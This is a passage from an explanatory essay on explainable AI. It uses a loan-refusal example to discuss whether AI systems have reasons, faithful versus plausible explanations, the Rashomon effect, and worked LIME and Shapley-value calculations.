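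Zerilli concedes that the network's aim, "assign a risk score", is trivial, but it at least rules out ulterior motives. A human parole officer may privately stand to gain from a prisoner's release, so we can't safely infer the officer's decisions from their beliefs about crime.

On this view, an explanation lets people assess a decision if it is brief and predicts what the system will do with other inputs. We already accept such explanations from people. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that swayed the members, not what happened in their brains. Zerilli argues that a machine doing an official's job should, at least initially, face the same standard as the official. He doesn't claim that these explanations show that a decision is good. A network that separated wolves from huskies by detecting snow had, in Zerilli's terms, a belief that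 snow indicates a wolf, and anyone who knows about wolves can see that this is a poor reason.

The account works well for the lending rule up to a point. We could say that the lender's computer wants to avoid bad loans and believes that people with neither a long credit history nor low debt are bad risks, whatever their income. This description is short, and together with a belief about low incomes it predicts all eight decisions. But we could add that the computer believes short histories show irresponsibility, or that they show poverty, and the predictions would be the same, so Zerilli's two conditions can't settle the question Taylor raised about credit history.

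They can also cite the wrong factor. Zerilli imagines a model that uses criminal history and age, which are correlated with race in most datasets, but not race itself. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores accurately. Zerilli calls it misleading "in some measure" but still valuable, because it reflects a real correlation. By Davidson's standard it gives the wrong reason, because race did not cause the score inside the model. An auditor could show this by changing a prisoner's recorded race, but not their age or criminal history, and finding that the score stays the same.

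Zerilli accepts that we sometimes need to know more about how a system works, such as when it malfunctions or relies on a correlation that nobody understands. One model linked asthma with *recovery* from pneumonia, probably because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. We could correctly predict the model's output by saying that it believed asthma to be protective, but a hospital that acted on that belief could endanger patients.

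### Language models

Taylor's comparison with a cloud fits the lending rule better than it fits a system that can discuss the rule. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine whether large language models meet philosophers' conditions for having beliefs, desires and intentions. They consider separately whether the models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

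They think the evidence for representation is strong. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to work out the contents of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity alone. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model also played just as well when the researchers tested it on a quarter of the game's possibilities that they had left out of training, which suggests that it had done more than memorise games.

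It is harder to tell whether a model has dispositions to act. Some philosophers, including Dennett and Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. They treat the two as linked, since to want something is to be disposed to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Coding agents built on language models look promising by this standard because they break a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the user's instructions set the agent's goals, that the agent may keep no memory between sessions, and that training and prompting may produce a mix of tendencies with no clear ranking of aims.

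Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability, because slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's answer. One response is that each conversation creates a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a single aim, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the model's answers, and that its answers don't always match its beliefs. If the second response is right, a model could have reasons for its outputs even though its statements were poor evidence of those reasons. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

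A common objection is that a language model only multiplies matrices or predicts the next word, so we don't need beliefs to explain what it does. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reply that this objection succeeds only if the mechanical explanation competes with the one in terms of beliefs and is better. We can explain what a person does in terms of neurons and still explain it in terms of beliefs, so the critic has to say why machines are different. They add that "it predicts the next word" fits everything a model might write and doesn't help anyone predict which problems the model can solve.

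Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. On this view, the fact that people readily attribute beliefs and desires to chatbots is some evidence that chatbots have them, although further findings could overturn it. The evidence is rather weak, since people also attributed such states to ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot. The view covers only states that we can understand in undemanding terms, for instance as internal representations with the right causes and effects. It doesn't extend so easily to consciousness, moral agency or rational deliberation. This limits its use against Taylor, because a system could have beliefs and desires in the undemanding sense and still never take anything to count in favour of an action, which may be what acting for a reason requires.

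None of this would help the applicant if the lender used a scoring network to decide on her application and a separate chatbot to write the letter explaining the refusal. Even if the chatbot had beliefs about credit history, they wouldn't have caused the refusal.

### Taking on commitments

The philosopher Robert Brandom sets a more demanding standard, under which giving a reason is a move in a social practice. Someone who makes a claim takes on a *commitment*, and others can hold the speaker to what follows from it. The speaker also needs *entitlement*, the right to make the claim, and can lose it when the claim conflicts with the speaker's other commitments. Other people keep score of both. What follows from a claim depends on the other claims it is combined with. For example, we can infer from "it's red" that a raspberry is ripe, but that a blackberry isn't.

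A loan officer who says "we refused you because your credit history is short" is also committed to the claims that the length of a credit history bears on risk and that, other things being equal, a longer one would have helped. If the applicant finds someone with the same record whom the lender approved, the officer must explain the difference or withdraw the reason.

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied this standard to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in November 2025, using three prompts. The first asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model preferred regulation, partly because such products can give "genuine comfort". When asked to reconsider in terms such as "commodification of intimacy", it agreed that these concerns were serious but kept its conclusion, arguing that we regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. The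 third prompt told it to suppose that long-term studies had found that the products increased withdrawal and worsened mental health. The model acknowledged the conflict with its earlier answer and said that a ban would become easier to defend, but it kept to phrases like "if the data showed" and never withdrew the claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that the model described how a view should be revised but did not quite revise its own.

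This is one short conversation with one model, and the verdict depends on how strictly we read it. A careful person who heard about an imaginary study might also answer in conditionals, and Muhammad admits that people often fail to revise their views cleanly. A model could pass a test like this and still not meet Brandom's standard, because the standard also concerns who answers for a claim afterwards. A lender can honour what it told an applicant, or compensate her if it misled her. If a chatbot's letter commits anyone to anything, it most obviously commits the company that sent it. On this account, the institution may be giving the reason even if a model wrote every word.

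### Charity and its limits

Dennett's strategy is a form of *intentional interpretation*, which makes sense of behaviour by ascribing beliefs, aims and reasons to whatever produces it. (Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" differently, to mean turning one explanation into another.) Davidson's version relies on a principle of charity. We can't work out what someone believes from behaviour alone, because almost any behaviour fits almost any belief if we adjust the person's desires to match. So we start by assuming that the person is mostly right about the world and mostly reasons well, then look for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of everything they do.

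Charity narrows the possible interpretations but does not always leave only one. Suppose a lender rejects applicants with short credit histories. It may want to avoid losses and believe that these applicants default more often. Or it may want wealthy customers who might buy its other products, and believe that these applicants tend to be poor. Both explanations make the lender rational, and both fit every refusal so far. An interpreter might distinguish them by seeing how the lender treats a wealthy applicant with no credit history, or by reading its internal emails.

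Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a similar problem for attempts to find beliefs by looking inside a language model. Philosophers distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A loan officer may accept an applicant's stated income in order to process a form without believing it. Finding what looks like a model's internal marker for "true" doesn't show whether the model believes the marked sentences or only accepts them, since both would guide its output. The marker may not even track truth, because if experts believe nearly all the true sentences in the test set, a marker for "what experts believe" would give much the same results.

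We distinguish belief from acceptance in people by changing the circumstances. Acceptance varies with the stakes, whereas belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to study models across many settings, varying the prompts, available tools and earlier conversation, and to combine this with work on the models' internals. They add that researchers could learn much of what they need to predict and steer models without addressing whether the models have mental states. That seems right for prediction, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know on what grounds a model refused her.

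An interpreter can also be too charitable. Some language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". As Grzankowski and colleagues explain, models receive text in chunks, which here might be "str", "aw" and "berry", and have no direct access to single letters. The mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Someone who knows about the chunks can predict similar mistakes with other words, and crediting the model with an odd belief about spelling adds nothing.

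Social scientists have faced the same choice when studying unfamiliar cultures, where a practice that looks irrational to a visitor may make sense to the people who follow it. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, argue that the pragmatic and pluralist approaches developed for those cases can help with language models. They think these approaches also help show when behaviour really is irrational and needs a non-rational explanation. For a lender, this means checking for ordinary faults before looking for a rationale. If a model refuses everyone whose surname contains an apostrophe, the cause is probably a badly formatted file.

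### When nobody can recover a reason

An applicant needs a *retrievable reason*, a consideration that helped produce the output and that someone can recover, state and check. She can get one without anyone settling whether models have minds. The lending rule has such a reason if its programmer thought that short credit histories predicted default and included credit history for that reason. That belief shaped the rule that produced the refusal, and anyone with the records can check whether it was correct.

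Sometimes a model's output has a cause but no reason behind it. Suppose that, by chance, past borrowers who applied to a lender on a Tuesday defaulted slightly more often, and a network learned to mark down Tuesday applications. An engineer who discovered this and described it precisely would have found a cause of some refusals, but not a reason for them, because applying on a Tuesday doesn't count against a borrower and nobody ever thought it did.

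In a large model, the computation behind an output may be spread over too many parts for anyone to describe. The psychologist David Marr wrote in 1977 of problems that only many processes acting at once can solve, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Zerilli puts neural networks and human practical reasoning in this class. If a thousand features each contributed slightly to a refusal, a list of the top three would predict the model's other decisions badly, and the full list would be too long to use. There might be no single feature whose removal would have changed the result.

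A model may also be unable to report something inside it that guides its output. The Othello model's internal activity tracked the board position, but the model produced only moves, so researchers had to build a probe to discover the tracking. Language models can produce sentences about themselves, but researchers need experiments to establish whether those sentences describe what happened inside the model.

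Finally, several accounts may fit the evidence equally well. An outsider can't tell the "and/or" rule from the points system without looking inside the lender's computer. Even someone who looked inside and found the points system couldn't tell whether credit history counts as a sign of responsibility or of wealth, because the weights are 2, 1 and 1 either way. A programmer who had chosen those weights could say which she meant, but if a training algorithm set them, there may be no fact about which sign credit history is counted as.

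## What separates an explanation from a guess

A lender that uses a neural network can nearly always give some account of why it refused a loan, even if nobody has found the reason. A clerk can write a letter, or a program can fit a simple formula to the network's decisions and report it. Either account might be right, but the applicant usually can't tell.

### Faithful accounts and plausible ones

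An account is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model does, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that researchers often conflated the two or didn't say which they were measuring.

An account can have either property without the other. Suppose the lender's letter gives the applicant's frequent job changes as the reason for its decision. She has changed jobs often and knows that lenders worry about it, so she believes the letter. But the lending rule doesn't use job changes, so the letter is plausible but unfaithful. A note stating the points system in bare symbols might have been faithful, but she would have learned nothing from it. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which deals with software that detects fake reviews, describes the same two failures: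 rationales that are faithful to the model but that nobody can use, and friendly stories only loosely based on what the model did.

The design of some systems makes the second failure likely. Jacovi and Goldberg describe programs that learn to write explanations from examples written by people. These programs learn what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing guarantees that their text matches the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend could mistake a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the real basis of the prediction. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because a plausible explanation convinces people whether or not the model is correct.

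Asking people to rate explanations can't settle whether they are faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people do their jobs can't settle it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model at the right times, even though the highlighting didn't reflect how the model reached its answers.

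Researchers therefore use indirect tests, which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to three assumptions:

- *The model assumption.* Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different accounts of two models that make the same decisions.
- *The prediction assumption.* On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method should then give similar accounts of similar cases with similar outcomes.
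- *The linearity assumption.* Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Researchers can then erase the parts that a method ranks highest and see whether the decision changes.

The loan example breaks all three. The "and/or" rule and the points system make the same eight decisions by different computations, so a method that described both correctly would fail the first test. Applicants (1,0,0) and (0,0,0) differ in one feature and the lender refuses both, but only the second refusal involves income. A long credit history makes no difference to someone whose income is too low or whose debt is already low, so the features don't contribute independently. Failing one of these tests is a reason to examine a method more closely, but doesn't prove its account wrong.

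Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to assess how faithful a method is for a particular task or group of inputs, rather than treat faithfulness as all or nothing. Any account simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input where the two differ. The choice of group matters because a rule that looks only at income could match the model for every other kind of applicant and still fail for the kind who asked for the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available measures rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model.

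### Guesses and hypotheses

An account is a guess if the available evidence doesn't favour it over its rivals. A guess may be true, and the person making it may feel sure of it. A hypothesis may begin with no more support than a guess, but it has testable consequences that its rivals lack.

An adviser who knows only the applicant's three values and the refusal, and blames her short credit history, is guessing, because her debt would explain the refusal equally well. If the adviser can submit test applications, the guess becomes a testable hypothesis. The lender approves (1,1,0), so a long history would have been enough. It also approves (1,0,1), so low debt would have been enough. The adviser now has good evidence for a fuller explanation, that the lender refused her because she had neither.

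The adviser still has to guess whether the lender's computer uses and/or rules or counts points, but a programmer with access to the code could find out in minutes. So whether an account is a guess depends on the person's evidence as well as on what the account claims.

Even the programmer of a large network has no correct explanation to check an account against. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose checking for consistency instead. Each explanation method must first give similar accounts of similar cases and different accounts of different ones. Researchers then compare several methods with the same goal, which should agree about the same case but not about everything. Scientists reason similarly when they trust a result more because several independent techniques produce it.

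Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. If two methods share a flaw, such as assuming that features contribute independently, their agreement about the lending rule is weak evidence that they are right. Requiring similar accounts of similar cases also raises the problem with (1,0,0) and (0,0,0), unless researchers define "similar" very strictly. Still, if two methods give incompatible accounts of the same refusal, at least one is wrong, and an applicant who has only those two accounts can't tell which.

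### Three charges against post-hoc accounts

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that the leading post-hoc methods present something like guesses as if they were reasons. The methods they criticize fit a simple, readable model to an opaque one and then report how the simple model works. They object that the resulting accounts are not unique, not sincere, and produced after the fact.

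In one hypothetical example, a law school admits students using only their undergraduate grade average and their score on the LSAT, an entrance test. It uses a small neural network, which makes 6 mistakes on 150 invented applicants, compared with 9 for a simple linear formula. On a chart of the two scores, the network's boundary between admission and rejection is a curve, and an explanation program approximates part of it with a straight line. The line and the curve almost coincide near the average applicant. But for someone with an LSAT score of 175, the minimum grade average is about 3.0 according to the line and 3.4 according to the network.

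The program could draw a different line for that applicant, leaving the school with two lines, each of which would admit somebody the network rejected. The objection is that the accounts are *not unique*. Babic and Cohen compare this to phoning a late friend's partner and hearing that the friend could have a work emergency. A work emergency fits the facts, but so does a traffic jam, so the answer doesn't help anyone decide whether to buy the friend's cinema ticket.

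Babic and Cohen illustrate *insincerity* with a man whose date tells him she never goes out with men under six feet tall. A month later he finds out she is seeing someone who is 5′8″. They argue that a method which fits a new line to each applicant gives explanations that are insincere by design, though they don't think the algorithm chooses to deceive people.

In their example of an explanation made *after the fact*, a defendant asks a clerk why a judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison. The defendant hadn't, so the clerk gives that as the reason. But if everyone who got parole had been wearing a blue T-shirt, the clerk could have found that pattern the same way.

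This last charge is the weakest, because pathologists also work after the fact and some of their explanations are well supported. The clerk's mistake was relying on an untested pattern. If the clerk could resubmit the defendant's file with a diploma added, or send him back in a different shirt, the judge's answers would help to distinguish the diploma story from the T-shirt story. Explanation programs can run this kind of test on a model by changing its inputs. Babic and Cohen therefore go too far when they say that such programs can't distinguish the two stories, although the comparison to the clerk is fair for a program that only looks for patterns in past decisions.

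More than one account isn't always a fault either. "A long credit history would have been enough" and "low debt would have been enough" are both true of the applicant. The lender can also give a different reason to someone with a low income without misleading anybody. Accounts become a problem when they contradict each other, as the two straight lines do, or when someone presents an account of one case as a general rule, as the man's date did.

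Babic and Cohen also discuss an objection from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who holds that a decision needs legitimate reasons, but not necessarily the ones that produced it. On this view, a bank could cite a low credit score as a normative reason, provided the score really was low, and leave out its motivating reason. Babic and Cohen reply that people who ask for a reason want the actual one. If the man's date had told him that height was a permissible reason but not hers, he would hardly have been satisfied. Hadfield's standard alone also wouldn't expose a bank that refused someone because of her race but cited her short credit history.

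### Idealisation and deception

A simplified account of a model is usually false in places, but so are many good scientific theories. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as though they didn't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature the law still predicts how real gases behave, and learning it helps students understand gases better. Philosophers call such deliberate misrepresentations *idealisations*.

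Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses them to answer what he calls the rationalization objection:

1. The explanation model computes a different function from the opaque model.
2. It sometimes gives different outputs.
3. An explanation model with both of these features probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So post-hoc explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

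Fleisher accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. One of his examples is vampire bats, which feed regurgitated blood to hungry neighbours. To explain how this behaviour could evolve, biologists use a model in which bats benefit in the long run from sharing with others that share. In the model, bats interact only in pairs, reproduce asexually and live in an infinite population. These assumptions are false, but they remove complications that would hide the effect of sharing.

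Fleisher gives three signs that a misrepresentation is an idealisation and not just a mistake: it makes the model simple enough to understand, flags what makes no important difference, and focuses attention on one causal pattern. A program that greys out everything in a photograph except the cat's face does all three. He answers the worry that such accounts are "just-so stories" by pointing out that we can often understand complex phenomena only through imperfect models, which we judge by their predictions and other virtues.

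But an explanation can easily show these signs and still be wrong about the applicant's own case. The income-only rule is simple, marks credit history and debt as unimportant, and focuses on one pattern, yet it gets her case wrong. Fleisher treats the signs only as evidence, which further findings could overturn, and concedes that successful uses of current methods may be rare. He has a good answer to the claim that false accounts can never explain, but an applicant still needs to know whether to rely on the account she received.

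Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, offers a way to tell an explanation from a guess by contrasting the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the 5-kilometre limit.

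Sullivan's procedure starts with the purpose of an explanation, such as understanding a model or helping someone reverse a decision. Researchers then identify the kind of idealisation involved and test whether it meets its own standards. Finally, they check how the people who receive the explanation understand it. For the testing stage, Sullivan borrows a standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, under which an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She considers three ways to apply it:

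- *Map.* The explanation model e gives the same output as the opaque model b for every input, so e(x) = b(x) for all x.
- *Elimination.* Removing any set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the opaque model's decision unchanged.
- *Probability.* A test such as map holds with a probability above some threshold.

Suppose the lender approves someone with all three features, (1,1,1), and a program attributes the approval to income alone. The lender would still approve her without the long history, (1,0,1), or without the low debt, (1,1,0). But it would refuse her without both, (1,0,0), so the explanation fails elimination. By contrast, the explanation "she had neither a long history nor low debt" passes elimination for the refused applicant, because the lender would still refuse her if her income were low.

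The income-only rule, which is right in seven cases out of eight, would pass the probability test at an 80% threshold. That might be good enough for an engineer looking for faults, but Sullivan notes that users may want the actual reason for a decision, not the most probable one. She concludes that leading methods for scoring features often risk failing as idealisations. Counterfactual explanations are also risky, even when each one is true, because someone has to choose which of many possible changes to report.

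Even an account that passes the tests can mislead a reader who doesn't know its limits. If the lender tells the applicant that either a long history or low debt would have been enough, it should add that this holds only while her income stays above the threshold.

### From the model to the world

People often want an explanation of a model to tell them something about the world as well. Scientists in fields from neuroscience to economics train models on data, explain the models, and use the explanations to learn about whatever the data describe. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, represent this practice as a chain:

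f ← h* ← g*

Here f is the true relationship in the world, h* is the trained model that approximates it, and g* is the explanation that approximates the model. Scientists test the model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what actually happens, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither test shows whether the model works the same way as the world. Oh and Jin conclude that even a perfectly faithful account of a perfectly reliable model couldn't, by itself, show how the world works.

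Suppose wealth is what enables people to repay loans, and the wealthy borrowers are exactly the ones with long credit histories. A model that uses credit history could predict repayment perfectly, and an explanation that it uses credit history would be faithful to the model. But it would be wrong to conclude that a long history makes people repay. If a lender helped poor customers build long histories, they would be no better able to repay.

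Some philosophers argue that a good enough record of prediction justifies believing a model without knowing how it works. Oh and Jin accept this for beliefs about predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, but not for beliefs about the mechanism that produces repayment. They also distinguish claims about how something *actually* works from claims about how it *possibly* works. An explanation of a model can suggest how something possibly works, but even then scientists need outside evidence, because the model may be using some quirk of its training data. That evidence might come from established theory, similar systems or experiments. For loans, a regulator could compare borrowers who are equally wealthy but have credit histories of different lengths.

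By this argument, the applicant can still learn why the lender's model refused her, but a faithful answer won't show her whether people like her really are bad risks.

### The Rashomon effect

Many models may fit a lender's records equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes Breiman's example of two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the standard checks but give different pictures of what produced the data.

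*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the ε-Rashomon set as all models whose loss, a measure of error, is within a relative tolerance ε of the best loss observed. If the best model has a loss of 0.100 and ε is 5%, every model with a loss up to 0.105 belongs to the set.

Suppose that in the lender's old records, everyone with a long credit history had low debt and everyone with a short one had high debt. Three rules would then fit those records equally well, because they disagree only about combinations the lender has never seen.

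| Applicant | A and B | A and C | A and (B or C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1), in the records | approve | approve | approve |
| (1,0,0), in the records | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| (1,1,0), never seen | approve | refuse | approve |
| (1,0,1), never seen | refuse | approve | approve |

The applicant fails all three rules. A faithful explanation of the first would be that she needed a long credit history, and a faithful explanation of the second would be that she needed low debt. If she built up a long credit history and then applied to a lender using the second rule, she would be refused again. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a similar case, the "Rashomon quartet", in which four models perform almost identically on an artificial dataset but have significantly different explanations.

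The lender uses only one of these rules, so a tested account of its decision isn't a guess just because the other rules exist. But the account may not apply to another lender, or to the same lender after it retrains its model. The effect also gives some applicants a new reason to complain. If the lender uses the first rule, it refuses applicant (1,0,1), whom two equally well-supported rules would approve, and it may have no good reason for choosing the first rule.

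A faithful method should give different explanations for models that work differently, but some metrics don't score it higher for doing so. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes two models that make similar predictions from the same two features. The first gives the features weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the second gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Some metrics score the same explanation highest for both models, even though the first feature matters relatively more in the first model.

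According to Rudin, the effect is strongest when outcomes are noisy, meaning that the same features can go with different results. For example, two borrowers with identical records may differ in whether they repay a loan because one loses her job. The effect is weaker in tasks such as recognising chairs, where the same picture always has the same correct answer. Rudin also concludes that if many different models predict about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple enough for people to read. The lender could use one of those instead of explaining an opaque model afterwards.

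## How post-hoc methods build an account of a decision

A lender that keeps an opaque model can still explain its decisions afterwards, usually with a method from one of four families. Local surrogate models, Shapley values and gradients produce a *feature attribution*, a score for each feature meant to measure how much it contributed to the output. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the output.

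All of these methods compare the case with other cases, real or invented. Mittelstadt and colleagues ask, "the contribution compared to what?" To measure how much someone's salary affected a loan decision, a method has to try a different salary, and nothing in the model determines which one. Even in the loan example, with only seven other applicants to choose from, the choice changes the answer. Below, f(A,B,C) is the lender's decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The applicant was refused, so f(1,0,0) = 0.

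### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses a simple model to imitate a complicated one near a single case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents it as a method for any classifier, since it needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

1. The user describes the case as a set of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph.
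2. The program makes many variations of the case by removing parts at random.
3. It runs the original model on each variation and records the output.
4. It gives each variation a weight, which is smaller the more the variation differs from the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the outputs, with most attention to the variations that have the largest weights. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation.

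In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² and π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²).

The sum runs over the variations z, and D(x,z) is the distance between z and the original case x. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. The term Ω penalizes complexity and in practice limits the explanation to a fixed number of features.

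Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave large coefficients to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The developers could then see that the classifier's accuracy was no guide to how it would do on other text.

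LIME users must choose the parts into which an input is divided, the distance measure, the kernel width and the number of features to report. The choice of parts limits what an explanation can contain. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia, a list of image patches won't reveal this, since the colour covers the whole image. The standard software also sorts numerical features into ranges before fitting. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) omits this step from its definition of LIME.

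For the loan, suppose we fit g = w₀ + w_A·A + w_B·B + w_C·C to the applicant and the three people who each differ from her in one feature.

- (0,0,0), refused: w₀ = 0
- (1,0,0), refused: w₀ + w_A = 0, so w_A = 0
- (1,1,0), approved: w₀ + w_A + w_B = 1, so w_B = 1
- (1,0,1), approved: w₀ + w_A + w_C = 1, so w_C = 1

The fit is perfect for these four people, and income has no weight at all.

Suppose we fit the same kind of model to all eight possible applicants and count each one equally. Because every combination of features occurs exactly once, the best weight for each feature is the approval rate among applicants who have it minus the rate among those who don't.

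- Income: 3/4 − 0/4 = 0.75
- Long history: 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25
- Low debt: 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25

Income now has three times the weight of each of the other two features. The constant is −0.25, so the model gives the applicant a score of 0.5, halfway between refusal and approval.

LIME's kernel gives results between these two. If D² is the number of features on which a person differs from the applicant, each difference multiplies that person's weight by exp(−1/σ²). This has the same effect as drawing people at random who share each of her values with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). Income matters only for people with a long history or low debt, who are drawn with probability 1 − p². A long history matters only for people who have sufficient income and don't have low debt, who are drawn with probability p². The same reasoning applies to low debt, so the feature weights are 1 − p² for income and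 p² for each of the others.

| Kernel width σ | Income | Long history | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Very large | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Local explanations of the same applicant under the same rule can differ depending on the neighbourhood chosen. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, compare choosing a neighbourhood to directing a driver who wants to go north. Pointing north is enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back, and for a very long one the driver should ignore the compass and find the motorway. They also fit straight lines to one curve over ranges of different sizes around the same point. Some lines slope up and others down, so two users could reach opposite conclusions about whether a higher value helps.

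### Sharing out a difference

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for people who earn something together to divide it according to what each contributed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known explanation method based on this idea. SHAP divides a model's output among its input features according to how much each contributed.

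We start from some reference output and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time. Each feature gets the change in output that occurs when its turn comes. Because that change can depend on which features went before, we repeat the process for every possible order and take the average. The score for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and n is the number of features. The value v(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

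The scores always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference output. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) therefore interpret them as contrastive explanations of why the applicant got one result and the reference case got another.

If the reference is (1,1,1), an approved applicant with all three features, switching income changes nothing because both people have sufficient income, so φ_A = 0. Switching whichever of B and C comes first also changes nothing, since the other is still enough for approval. Switching the second turns the approval into a refusal, a change of −1. B comes after C in three of the six orders, so φ_B = 3/6 × (−1) = −1/2, and φ_C is the same. The three values sum to −1, the applicant's 0 minus the reference's 1.

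For a different reference we can average over all eight applicants. Now v(S) is the approval rate among everyone who shares the applicant's values for the features in S:

- v(none) = 3/8
- v(A) = 3/4
- v(B) = v(C) = 1/4
- v(A,B) = v(A,C) = 1/2
- v(B,C) = v(A,B,C) = 0

In the order A, B, C, the rate goes from 3/8 to 3/4 to 1/2 to 0, so the changes are +3/8, −1/4 and −1/2. The other orders work in the same way.

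| Order | Income (A) | History (B) | Debt (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +3/8 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| A, C, B | +3/8 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| B, A, C | +1/4 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | −1/8 | −1/4 |
| C, A, B | +1/4 | −1/2 | −1/8 |
| C, B, A | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| Average | +5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 |

These scores add up to −9/24, or −3/8, which is her result of 0 minus the average of 3/8. Compared with the average applicant, her income helped her, but her history and debt outweighed it. Nobody receives a decision of 3/8. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes the general point that the average output is the natural thing to compare an unexpected result with, even though no possible case may have that output.

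Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have three attractive properties: the scores add up to the output, missing features get no credit, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that the proof takes v as given, while people define v in several ways that give very different results. They call the uniqueness result meaningless for this purpose. The two calculations above support their objection, since they give different Shapley values for the same refusal.

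Any feature on which the applicant and a single reference case agree gets a score of zero. This is why income scored zero against (1,1,1), and it would have done so under any lending rule. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest making use of this. If a lender picks a reference person of the applicant's own age, the explanation will leave out age, which she can't change, and focus on things she can. A careless choice of reference can also make the explanation uninformative. People often use a reference with every feature set to zero, although *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. Here that person is (0,0,0), whom the lender also refuses, so there is no difference between the two decisions to divide among the features, and all three score zero.

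When the reference is an average, the user must also decide how to fill in the features that haven't yet been switched. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways: drawing their values at random from the data, drawing them only from people who resemble the applicant on the features already switched, or following a causal model of how the features affect one another.

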